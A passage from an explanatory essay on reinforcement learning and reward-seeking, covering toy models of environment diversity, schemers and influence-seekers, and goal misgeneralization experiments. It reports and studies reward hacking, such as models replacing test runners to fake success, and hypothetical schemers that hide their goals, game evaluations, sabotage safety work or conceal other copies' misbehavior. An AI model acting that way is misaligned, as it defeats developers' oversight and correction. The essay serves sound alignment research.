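| Quantity | Starting value | Push, one environment | Push, 1,000 environments |
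|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reasoning about reward (p) | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.30 |
| Success with that reasoning (s) | 0.8 | 0.00016 | 0.16 |
| Success without it (l) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 in each |

With one environment, local skill improves about 800 times faster than p, the tendency to reason about reward. By the time local skill reaches 80% and reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage, p has risen only from 0.1% to about 0.10008%. After that, local skill does better and training starts to lower p.

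With 1,000 environments, training in each one raises p slightly, and together these increases are larger than the increase in any one local skill. They also get larger as p grows. The model starts reasoning about reward in more than half of its attempts when local skill has reached only about 72%.

This comparison assumes that each environment gets as much training as the single one did. If total training were fixed instead, all the pushes in the right-hand column would be 1,000 times smaller. Their ratios would be the same, but training might end before any of them had much effect.

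*Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can also win in a single environment if its success rate starts no higher than that of local skill but improves much faster. This might happen if thinking about the grader helps an agent discover good strategies. A commenter on the essay suggests that the opposite is also plausible, because a drive specific to one kind of task may make the best strategies for that task easier to notice.

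### Critical diversity

The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It rises as the starting value of p falls. While p is small, the outcome of the example depends on p and the number of environments N only through their product, so an agent that starts out reasoning about reward a tenth as often needs ten times as many environments. With the starting skills above and very long training, reward-seeking wins once N × p exceeds roughly 0.4.

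| Starting chance of reasoning about reward | Approximate critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 environments |
| 0.1% | 400 environments |
| 0.01% | 4,000 environments |
| 0.001% | 40,000 environments |

These points lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* also found nearly straight lines in simulations, including simulations where the environments varied in difficulty and similarity, and skills carried over only between similar environments.

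The result depends heavily on what carries over between environments. If local skill also carried over fully, the push on it would be 250 instead of 0.25. All three pushes would then be 1,000 times stronger than with one environment, so the agent would go through the same stages faster, and local skill would win again.

In the model, p counts only attempts in which reasoning about how to satisfy a grader guides the actions. Claude Mythos 5.1 often mentioned a grader at the start of reinforcement learning, but a mention isn't necessarily reasoning of this kind, so we can't conclude from the mentions alone that its p was far above every row of the table.

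### Assumptions and objections

*Physics of RL* sorts attempts into just two types. An agent that thinks about what the grader wants and one that thinks about the number stored in a particular memory location both count as reasoning about reward, so the model can't predict which of these an agent will pursue. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

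The model keeps habitual skill separate from reward-seeking skill, so an agent that gets better at coding by habit gets no better at coding while thinking about the grader. The essay calls this probably quite unrealistic. If reward-seeking could draw on habitual skill, it would win out over habits more easily. The model also simplifies by assuming that the agent trains on all environments at once and that the effects of different environments simply add up.

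The assumption that both approaches can eventually score perfectly works against reward-seeking. That assumption is false if some graders reward wrong answers that an agent would give only by thinking about the grader. If local skill could never exceed 90% while reward-seeking could reach 100%, the gap would never close, so reward-seeking would eventually win even in one environment, as in the earlier fixed-gap calculation.

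One commenter wanted the model to include how much training each skill takes. If a single skill at pleasing graders could replace thousands of local skills, it would take so much less training that the process should arrive at it from almost any starting point. But if pleasing the grader still requires the local skill for every task, then thinking about the grader is extra work, and it might be better for training to improve the local skill further. For difficult programming, the second possibility seems closer to the truth. Knowing exactly which tests will run doesn't tell the coding agent how to write a fast sorting algorithm, though it helps a lot if the agent can hardcode the answers.

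The same commenter noted that arithmetic probably generalizes very well and isn't reward-seeking. The same is probably true of debugging, reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. These skills belong to l in the equations. The 1,000-environment example assumes that nothing in l carries over, so it compares reward-seeking with an unusually weak competitor. A fairer comparison would be between two generally competent agents, only one of which also thinks about its grader, and the gap between them may be small.

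Nobody has tested the model on a real training run. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with purpose-built language models. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, fine-tune a language model to reason this way at a chosen rate, and then train it on larger and larger sets of environments. If the model is right, a lower starting rate should be enough with a larger set. Other work has since examined some of the model's parts separately.

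### When both approaches earn full reward

In the equations above, training stops changing p once the two skills are equal, so the agent keeps whatever mixture it has. The result changes if some attempts still fail. Barzdukas and colleagues analyzed a policy that picks one of several fixed component policies, with adjustable weights. They proved that components earning less than the maximum die out, and that among those earning the maximum, the more common one keeps gaining on the less common one. It gains because it is sampled more often and so gets more of the updates.

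For example, suppose the agent solves a task by habit in 30% of attempts and by reasoning about the grader in 3%, and fails in the other 67%. Both approaches earn a reward of 1 when they solve the task. By the time training has cut failures to 1%, the ratio of habit to reasoning about the grader has risen from 10:1 to about 130:1. Reasoning about the grader has fallen from 3% of attempts to 0.8%, even though it always earned full reward.

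This changes if developers penalize the network for drifting from the model it started as, which is common. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training with a very small penalty of this kind removes the failing strategies and otherwise preserves the starting model's preferences. The ratio in the example would end where it began, at 10 to 1, with grader reasoning used in about 9% of attempts. Without the penalty, they note, the policy collapses onto the successful strategies that were most likely at the start.

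A head start can also help an approach that earns less reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can hack all of them. If hacking starts out rare, the model first learns to solve tasks honestly and switches to hacking only if training goes on long enough, so the early habit might survive because training ends first. When each update uses few samples, chance in the first few steps can determine which approach the model learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that early goals also persisted in small maze agents and could inhibit later ones.

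Geodesic lists training on many tasks as an open extension of its model. Cheng and colleagues do cover many tasks, though for reasoning strategies in general and not for reward-seeking. In their analysis, the network first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. On a new task x′, training keeps the strategies with the highest value of

Σ c(x′, xᵢ) · 1[z works on xᵢ],

where the sum runs over the training tasks xᵢ. The factor c measures how much the network's representation of the new task overlaps with its representation of the training task, and the bracket equals 1 if the strategy works there and 0 if it doesn't.

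Suppose a new task overlaps equally with three training tasks. A habit that works on one of them scores 1, while working out what the grader will check works on all three and scores 3, so only the general strategy survives. This agrees with Mallen. But careful debugging might also work on all three. The two general strategies would then tie, and the outcome would depend on the starting model's preference between them. If the new task overlaps with only one training task, the narrow habit ties with them too. The formula assumes that the network's representations stay fixed during training, but in real networks they change.

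Cheng and colleagues also compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each version answered 240 questions 16 times, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Training therefore mostly concentrated the model on strategies it already used, which supports the toy model's emphasis on the starting share.

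### Thresholds of variety in real networks

Networks trained to predict correct answers switch from narrow solutions to general ones when their tasks become varied enough. In one standard experiment, a network sees input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule and must predict the output for a new input. Researchers draw the training rules from a fixed set. If the set is small, the network learns the rules in it and works out which one is in use, but if the set is large enough, the network learns a general method that also handles new rules. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports the switch at somewhat fewer than 2^15 (about 33,000) rules.

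*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between error and complexity. Memorizing gets more complex with every rule in the set, while the general method does not. But memorizing fits the training tasks better, because it uses the fact that no other rules occur. At intermediate levels of variety, the paper's networks therefore learned the general method first, then shifted to memorizing as training continued. This shift took disproportionately longer as variety increased.

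This supports the idea of a critical diversity, but only by analogy, since these networks learn from correct answers and receive no reward. The return to memorizing also suggests that a general solution may not last once learned. If a patchwork gets even slightly more reward than an agent that sometimes misjudges its grader, long training on a fixed set of environments could bring the patchwork back.

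### How far hacking habits carry over

The toy model distinguishes a tendency to reason about reward from skill at doing so. Some evidence suggests that the two generalize differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports fine-tuning models on 13 ways of exploiting faulty graders for code and testing them on 13 others. When a prompt told the models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

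The two models were similarly skilled at exploiting unfamiliar graders, but only one had developed much of a tendency to do so unasked. Critical diversity could therefore differ greatly between models with similar abilities. However, these models learned from written examples of exploits. When EleutherAI instead trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to.

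*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, comes closest to testing varied training. They used reinforcement learning to train two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding environments whose graders the models could exploit. They didn't teach the models any exploits beforehand, and they designed some environments so that no single exploit would work on every task.

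Both models learned to hack, and they also began hacking more often in environments they hadn't trained on, but the increase was uneven. In one new environment, the models found and exploited the file containing the reward function when they looked, but they rarely looked. They tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have increased hacking fairly evenly wherever a score could be manipulated. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of specific tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

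This favors a patchwork over a reward-seeker, but some details suggest the opposite. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before it tried any of several different hacks. A single thought that leads to many kinds of hack looks more like a general motive, at least within coding. Kimi, however, never announced that it was going to cheat.

The environments may also have been less varied than they seemed. Almost all of them involved software engineering, and both models found a hack for the environments designed to prevent universal tricks. They replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The same habit could then pass thousands of different tests, although this hack hadn't become dominant when training ended.

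Yudelson and Ivanov add that they may have trained too briefly and that a slight length penalty may have discouraged the models from exploring. The toy model predicts few reward-seekers under those conditions too, so the experiment can't refute it. A better test would vary the number of environments while keeping the model and the amount of training per environment fixed. Yudelson and Ivanov trained on one broad collection, so their results don't show whether a broader one would have pushed either model past the threshold.

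## Other goals that fit every episode equally well

Varied training favors a general motive over a patchwork of narrow ones, but that motive need not be a desire for reward. An agent with any of several other single goals would earn just as much reward in every episode. Some of these goals are so close to reward that only unusual training setups can distinguish them from it. Others lead the agent to earn reward as a means to something much later.

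### Goals before, at and after reward

Mallen sorts these goals with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one event to another means the first helps cause the second. The coding agent's graph starts with the code it writes. The code affects the number of tests passed and the reward model's score, and both affect the reward. The reward leads to reinforcement, which gives the thinking behind the code more influence over the deployed model's behavior, and that behavior affects the world.

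In this simple version of the graph, the agent's actions affect the deployed model only through reward. A competent agent that pursues reward therefore does as well in training as any agent can. So does one that pursues a later effect of reward, as long as it realizes that it can achieve that effect only by earning reward.

| Place in the chain | Example of a goal | Does it earn full reward? |
|---|---|---|
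| Before reward | Pass the tests | Only where nothing else affects the score |
| At reward | Get the highest reward for this episode | Yes |
| Just after reward | Have influence over the deployed model | Yes, if influence depends only on reward |
| Long after reward | Control many computers in ten years' time | Yes, if earning reward is the best route there |

Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for agents that pursue their own selection or one of its close causes, such as reward. Agents that pursue a later consequence of selection are schemers. Goals aimed at outcomes that lead to reward usually fit every episode only when several are combined, as in a patchwork.

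Some goals lie on a side branch of the graph. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file, where the software copies the reward. If the agent is too weak to edit the log, it has to earn the reward to get a high number, so training reinforces the goal and the goal fits perfectly. A stronger agent that can edit the log may do that instead of working, and then the goal no longer fits.

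A goal can also fit every episode because the AI holds a false belief. Redwood Research describes an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. When a faulty test requires a wrong answer, this AI gives the wrong answer and thinks it is helping. It gets as much reward as a reward-seeker, but it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. So when an agent loses reward on faulty tests, training could change its beliefs about what helps the user without changing its goal of helping.

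### Credit for a single action

An agent might care only about the return on its current action. The return comes between the reward and reinforcement in the graph, so it is a closer cause of selection than reward.

An agent that seeks return behaves differently from one that seeks the episode's total reward when developers judge the actions in an episode by different standards. For example, the coding agent might first write a plan and then the code, and the developers might credit each step only with its own rating.

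| Plan | Rating of the plan | Rating of the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Terse but more useful | 1 | 14 | 15 |

An agent that wants the highest total writes the terse plan, while one that cares about the return on each action writes the readable plan. Training reinforces the readable plan because the developers credit the planning step only with the plan's rating, so return-seeking fits better than seeking the total. Developers can create this kind of pressure on purpose by using a technique called Myopic Oversight with Non-myopic Approval, which adds a separate approval score to each action. Redwood Research expects this to favor return-seekers over agents that seek reward for the whole episode.

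Redwood Research considers return-seeking somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because the network can do little computation per token, though the agent could store most of the reasoning as habits.

### Being selected and deployed

An influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to shape the model's behavior, and it will give up reward if that helps. It would never need to if selection depended only on reward, but under some training algorithms, more reward doesn't always mean stronger selection. Clipping, for example, typically stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one update, so beyond some point extra reward has no effect.

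Suppose an advantage of 2 is enough to reach this limit. A safe plan always earns an advantage of 2, while a gamble earns 30 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2.1. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the gamble. Training strengthens the safe plan more, because the safe plan gets the full increase every time, while the gamble gets it one time in ten and is weakened the other nine times. An influence-seeker would choose the safe plan, but Redwood Research acknowledges that an agent that wants reward but cares little about very high rewards would too. Clipping therefore doesn't favor influence-seeking in particular.

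Developers create a bigger gap between seeking reward and seeking influence when they test models before deployment, because they can discard a model that earned high reward but fails a test. This adds a second path in the causal graph from the agent's actions to its influence that bypasses reward. In an honest test where developers offer a model control of its training, a reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows they will then discard it, while an influence-seeker should decline.

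An example with invented numbers shows what such a test does. Suppose that developers repeat the whole training process until a model passes.

| Kind of model | Share of training runs | Chance of passing | Share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Influence-seeker | 10% | 95% | 19% |
| Follows the developers' intentions | 30% | 95% | 57% |

About half of the runs pass the test. It removes most of the reward-seekers and nearly doubles the share of well-intentioned models, but it also nearly doubles the share of influence-seekers. The test doesn't distinguish between these last two kinds, so their ratio stays at three to one.

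These figures assume that the developers only discard models that fail and never train on the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this distinction matters a great deal. If developers resample until a model passes, the chance that it is aligned given that it passed is 57% in the example. If they instead train a model to pass, that chance may be little more than the original 30%, because training can find ways to pass that have nothing to do with alignment.

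In practice, developers usually change the training and test again rather than repeat the same process, and Redwood Research warns that such changes can make models better at gaming evaluations even if the evaluations stay out of training. The more often developers do this, the more their process selects for whatever passes their tests, and the less reason we have to expect a pure reward-seeker. Influence-seekers would then have an advantage if they could recognize the tests. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later Redwood Research essay, says that of all fitness-seekers, an AI that wants to be deployed "most blurs into scheming", since it might also conceal misbehavior by other copies of itself to avoid being withdrawn or retrained.

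### Reward beyond the current episode

Reward-seekers can also differ in whose reward they want. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* compares an agent that wants reward for the current episode with one that wants it for a larger self, such as every copy of the model with the same parameters. The larger self may come more naturally to a language model at first, because its training text usually refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual.

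An agent that wants reward for all its copies earns the same as one that wants reward only for the present episode, as long as episodes never affect one another. When they do, the agent that wants reward for its copies can earn less. Suppose the coding agent hardcodes an answer and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for reporting any cheating. An agent that wants reward only for the present episode reports what it did, while one that wants reward for all its copies might keep quiet so that the developers don't fix the faulty test, and would then score lower on the report.

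Training could respond to that loss by narrowing the agent's goal to the current episode, which may take only a small change because both goals aim at reward. Or it could teach the agent to report its cheating for now so that its wider goal survives, which would make the agent a kind of schemer. Among these types of reward-seeker, the essay tentatively gives 55% to seeking reward on the current episode, 25% to seeking reward beyond it while hiding this during training, and 20% to seeking reward beyond it without hiding this. These estimates rest partly on the expectation that near-future models won't be good at protecting their goals and that training episodes will increasingly interact.

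### The schemer's shorter goal

Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, and an agent may need to get through training to gain power. Many different long-term goals could therefore motivate an agent to earn reward. If training favors simple goals, it can select the simplest of these, which may be simpler than the single goal of maximizing reward for the episode.

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith estimates how much a schemer could save in this way. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took just one parameter would therefore save at most a millionth of the network's capacity by not having honesty as its goal.

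In fact it would save much less, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to score well. Only the number of parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal can differ. Carlsmith illustrates this with pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

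Some goals could take fewer bits to specify than others if networks could refer to some concepts more briefly. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database in which reward is at location 35,364 and some suitable long-term goal is among the first 100. Specifying the location of reward takes about 15 bits, and specifying the location of the long-term goal takes at most 7, so the schemer's goal needs at least 8 fewer bits. The database is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether real networks have anything like it.

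If simplicity decided which goal a model learns, and the simplest long-term goal were to maximize the amount of hydrogen, training should produce agents that want hydrogen even if every task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the order in which a network learns things probably affects its goals. One could answer that concepts that matter in training become simpler to use as goals, but few concepts matter more in training than the task and the reward, so this answer also favors non-schemers that pursue the task or the reward.

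Carlsmith also questions whether the usual reason for a simplicity prior applies to goals. A preference for simple patterns helps a network learn about the world if the world's patterns tend to be simple. But there is no fact about which goal is true, so a simple goal wouldn't be more accurate than a complicated one.

The number of possible long-term goals could still favor schemers. Suppose that each extra bit of length halves a solution's chance of being learned, and that a million long-term goals each take 20 more bits to specify than reward does. Since 2^20 is about a million, training would produce a schemer with one of these goals about as often as a reward-seeker, even though reward is far simpler than any one of them. This calculation assumes that all these goals would lead to equally good performance, which might not hold if schemers' extra reasoning makes them perform worse.

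### The step from the goal to reward

Before working out what the grader rewards, a schemer must reason from its long-term goal that it should earn reward, a step that a reward-seeker can skip. Carlsmith imagines a network that can do 10,000 sequential steps of computation, and supposes that this reasoning takes ten steps and must finish before the network can start on the task. The schemer then uses 0.1% of its sequential computation on the extra reasoning. It would have the overall advantage only if saving at most a millionth of the network's parameters mattered more than losing a thousandth of its computation. Carlsmith guesses that it doesn't.

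This comparison is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because nobody knows how much saving parameters matters in training relative to saving computation. The ten steps might also be no disadvantage if the network can do them alongside its work on the task, or if it has computation to spare.

A schemer could avoid repeating the reasoning by storing the conclusion "do well in training" as a habit. Carlsmith accepts that this would be easy but points out that a stored conclusion can take up parameters, just as a goal does. In the database illustration, the schemer would need up to 7 bits for its long-term goal and another 15 to refer to reward in the stored conclusion, or about 22 in total, compared with 15 for the reward-seeker. Under these assumptions, storing the conclusion saves time but eliminates the schemer's advantage in length.

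A schemer also has to decide when to stop earning reward and act on its real goal, and it can't store the answer because the right time depends on the situation. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a country where the police watch everyone, control much of the information people receive, and constantly set traps. Spending too much effort looking for an opportunity makes a schemer worse at its tasks, but if it saves effort by waiting for an unmistakable one, it may wait so long that its work helps the developers prevent AI takeovers.

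Some schemers might go further and sabotage safety research while still under human control. That takes more effort, because they have to do the damage and also hide it. A patient schemer can avoid this extra effort by behaving exactly like a reward-seeker until its opportunity comes, so almost nothing in training can distinguish the two.

### Whether unused reasoning withers

If seeking reward is always the right choice in training, a schemer never uses the part of its reasoning that would lead it to stop seeking reward. Redwood Research argues that this part might degrade or never develop, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward.

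In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith illustrates a related doubt about whether a schemer's values would survive. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist could easily come to love well-stacked bricks, and the plan would fail if the altruist ended up caring about nothing else. Trying hard may not prevent this, even though it seems to leave the machine only skill to improve, because skills, tastes and values are hard to separate.

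The machine in this story keeps changing the brain, but reward doesn't directly change a part of a network that has no effect on behavior. That part may shrink anyway, because developers often use weight decay, which makes every parameter slightly smaller at each update. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each update shrinks an unused parameter by a millionth, so 10,000 updates shrink it by only about 1%. At these settings, disuse alone would hardly weaken the schemer's reasoning. It would weaken faster if, for example, the extra reasoning reduced reward or updates for other skills happened to overwrite it.

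Whether training preserves a schemer's long-term goal also depends on whether the schemer has stored the conclusion that it should earn reward. If it works this out from the goal each time, weakening the goal would weaken its reason to earn reward, so training tends to preserve the goal. Once "do well in training" has become a habit, the agent can perform just as well without the original goal, and Carlsmith notes that training might then remove it. The habit therefore reduces the reasoning that scheming requires, but it also makes it easier for a schemer to turn into a reward-seeker.

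Training doesn't necessarily turn a schemer into a reward-seeker, though. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out to Carlsmith that a schemer's goal might drift. If an agent earns reward so that it can make paperclips later, changing "paperclips" to "staples" has no effect on its score. Many long-term goals would earn the same score, so the agent could drift from one to another and remain a schemer. But an agent that foresees this drift has less reason to earn reward for the sake of paperclips.

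The withering argument applies to influence-seekers too. If earning reward is the only way to gain influence during training, their readiness to use other ways may also fade. Tests before deployment would reward that readiness, but Redwood Research notes that these tests would also reward schemers for hiding their goals. Withering therefore gives no clear reason to expect influence-seekers rather than schemers.

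### Differences of a few bits

When several goals earn full reward in every episode, more reward of the same kind can't determine which one training will produce. The outcome depends on differences in length, speed and starting point, and the known estimates of the differences in length are small and uncertain. In the database illustration, the schemer's goal is 8 bits shorter than the reward-seeker's. If the schemer needed 10 bits to encode its reasoning about when to stop seeking reward, the reward-seeker would be simpler overall.

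Whether 8 bits matter depends on how strongly training favors shorter solutions. Carlsmith thinks the schemer's saving probably has little effect because 8 bits are a negligible part of a trillion-parameter network. But if each extra bit halved a solution's chance, 8 bits would make the shorter solution 256 times as likely, and the 50 bits that Carlsmith gives as a ceiling would make it about 10^15 times as likely. Real training probably doesn't follow such a strict rule, as Scherlis and Belrose argue, but nobody has measured how far it departs from the rule in selecting between goals, or how long these goals are in a real network.

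The argument from simplicity therefore can't show that reward is the most likely of the goals that fit perfectly, or that scheming is more likely. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans, if developers train it with standard methods on varied, long tasks. He gives simplicity little independent weight in this estimate and relies more on the range of goals that could motivate scheming, weighed against doubts about whether scheming would work and how much it would hurt the model's performance in training.

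An experiment could distinguish some of these goals without measuring their length. *11 open empirical problems in reward-seeking*, by the same team as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, acknowledges that all of the team's results fit both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose. It suggests changing what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing its grader. If the model stops trying to please the grader once it believes the grader has no power over its long-term goal, it was probably seeking approval as a means. If it keeps trying, it may want approval for its own sake, or pleasing the grader may have become such a strong habit that the model no longer consults its goal.

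## Experiments with small agents and with models that can reach their own reward

When several goals earn full reward in every training episode, researchers can sometimes tell which one an agent has learned by changing the environment after training. They first tried this with small game-playing agents. Other researchers gave agents and language models a way to alter their own reward to see whether they would use it.

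### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known early experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit every episode equally well.

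The agent saw only the screen pixels and trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind the agent.

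"Go to the right-hand end" could still mean either reaching the wall or continuing to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them.

So two parts of one system learned different proxies from the same episodes. The simplest rule for choosing actions evidently doesn't have to match the simplest rule for predicting reward. An agent that used this critic's estimates to plan would make the same mistake.

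Two maze experiments gave similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" are about equally short in English, so no one could have predicted the result from the length of the phrases.

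In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a means to reward, and Langosco and colleagues suggest it may have been easier to learn because it happened more often than the reward.

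### How many exceptions it takes to remove a proxy

Fairly little variety in training can be enough to prevent these mistakes. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level then went for coins wherever they were.

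Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal led to different behavior. The share needed to remove the proxy was about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a proxy goal. If total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and the proxy fails in a share α of levels, pursuing the proxy loses at most α reward on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore end with the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

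Abdel Sadek and colleagues then used a second algorithm to pick the training levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. This usually taught the agent the intended goal even when informative levels were much rarer. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible reward exactly, worked at every nonzero share of informative levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

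The method assumes that the reward is correct in those rare levels. If developers used it to train a coding agent and some of the tests were faulty, it would select the tasks where good code loses points and train the agent on them. That would remove the proxy "write good code" and favor scoring well with the grader, as Christiano's argument predicts.

### A price for complexity

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer an explanation based on simplicity. They analyze an idealized learner that, after n episodes, prefers the kind of policy with the lowest value of approximately

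n G + λ log n,

where G is the policy's average shortfall from the best possible reward, and λ measures its complexity. λ depends on how much of the nearby parameter space performs almost equally well, so it is related to the share of parameter space that produces a behavior.

Early on, a simple policy can beat a more complicated one that earns more reward. As n grows, the difference in reward outweighs the difference in complexity, and the learner switches to the more complicated policy. Elliott and colleagues tested this prediction on a simplified cheese game in which the cheese was often, but not always, in the top left corner. Their agents typically went through three stages.

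| Stage | Behavior | Average complexity (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner and takes the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

This theory supplies something that description length alone lacks, which is an exchange rate between complexity and reward. Two policies break even when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

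Going from the second stage to the third adds about 200 to λ. The idealized learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes if the corner policy lost 0.1 points of reward per episode, and after about 250,000 if it lost only 0.01 points.

Real training may not match these numbers, since Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely it resembles the idealized learner. Their experiment does support the predicted order, in which simple policies come first and more complicated, higher-reward policies come later. If training stops in the second stage, the agent seems to be aiming for the corner, even though further training would have changed that.

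### Several goals in one maze agent

"The agent wants the corner" can also be too simple a description. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of Langosco's maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

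Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork in the path, the researchers could predict the agent's choice 82% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. They concluded that it had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued, which makes the agent a small example of a patchwork of motives.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the location of the cheese. By raising one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. This is much better evidence of a goal inside the network than behavior alone, because changing the represented location changed where the agent went. However, the agent remained hard to steer toward some locations.

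### Why these agents reveal little about reward-seeking

The coin and maze agents learned from scratch, read no text and didn't receive their reward as an input, so they had no existing concept of reward that training could turn into a goal. Their behavior refutes the claim that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers, but it can't show what a language model that already knows about reward would learn to pursue.

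Even an agent that wanted reward might have run past the coin. The coin and the end of the level always went together in training, so the agent couldn't have known which of them produced the reward. Langosco's agent couldn't see its score or remember what it had tried. An agent that could do both might have noticed that reaching the wall gave no reward and gone back for the coin.

### Small agents that can alter their feedback

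In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated 3D world where the agents could tamper with their feedback. Those trained with standard algorithms learned to do so.

Suppose a supervisor gives an agent 1 point for working and 0 for pressing a button, but pressing the button adds 10 points to the feedback the agent receives. The agent then gets 1 point for working and 10 for pressing, so the updates strengthen pressing.

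In Uesato and colleagues' alternative, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and gets feedback on the other. If it presses the button in a fraction p of its steps, feedback on working averages 1 + 10p points and feedback on pressing averages 10p, so working is always 1 point ahead, however often the agent presses. Agents trained this way avoided tampering and still performed well on the task.

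The updates reinforced the button press for the points it added. This is enough to produce a habit, so the standard agents' tampering can be explained without a desire for high numbers. The guarantee depends on tampering raising all feedback by the same amount, so it wouldn't cover an agent that altered its supervisor's opinion of tampering in particular.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a similar result for agents with an internal signal, like fullness after a meal, that they could refill themselves. Agents trained with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, learned to refill it in both tasks tried, even though the total they could gain was limited. They did worse than agents with no such signal, but a modest penalty for refilling got them back to the task. The behavior thus depended on how much reward refilling brought during training, which is expected whether it was a habit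 or a goal.

Language models do similar things in small text-based worlds, sometimes without being trained in them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested them in a game about watering tomatoes. Stepping on one square makes every tomato look watered. This raises the observed score but not a hidden score based on the tomatoes that are actually watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed score and 3.41 on the hidden one.

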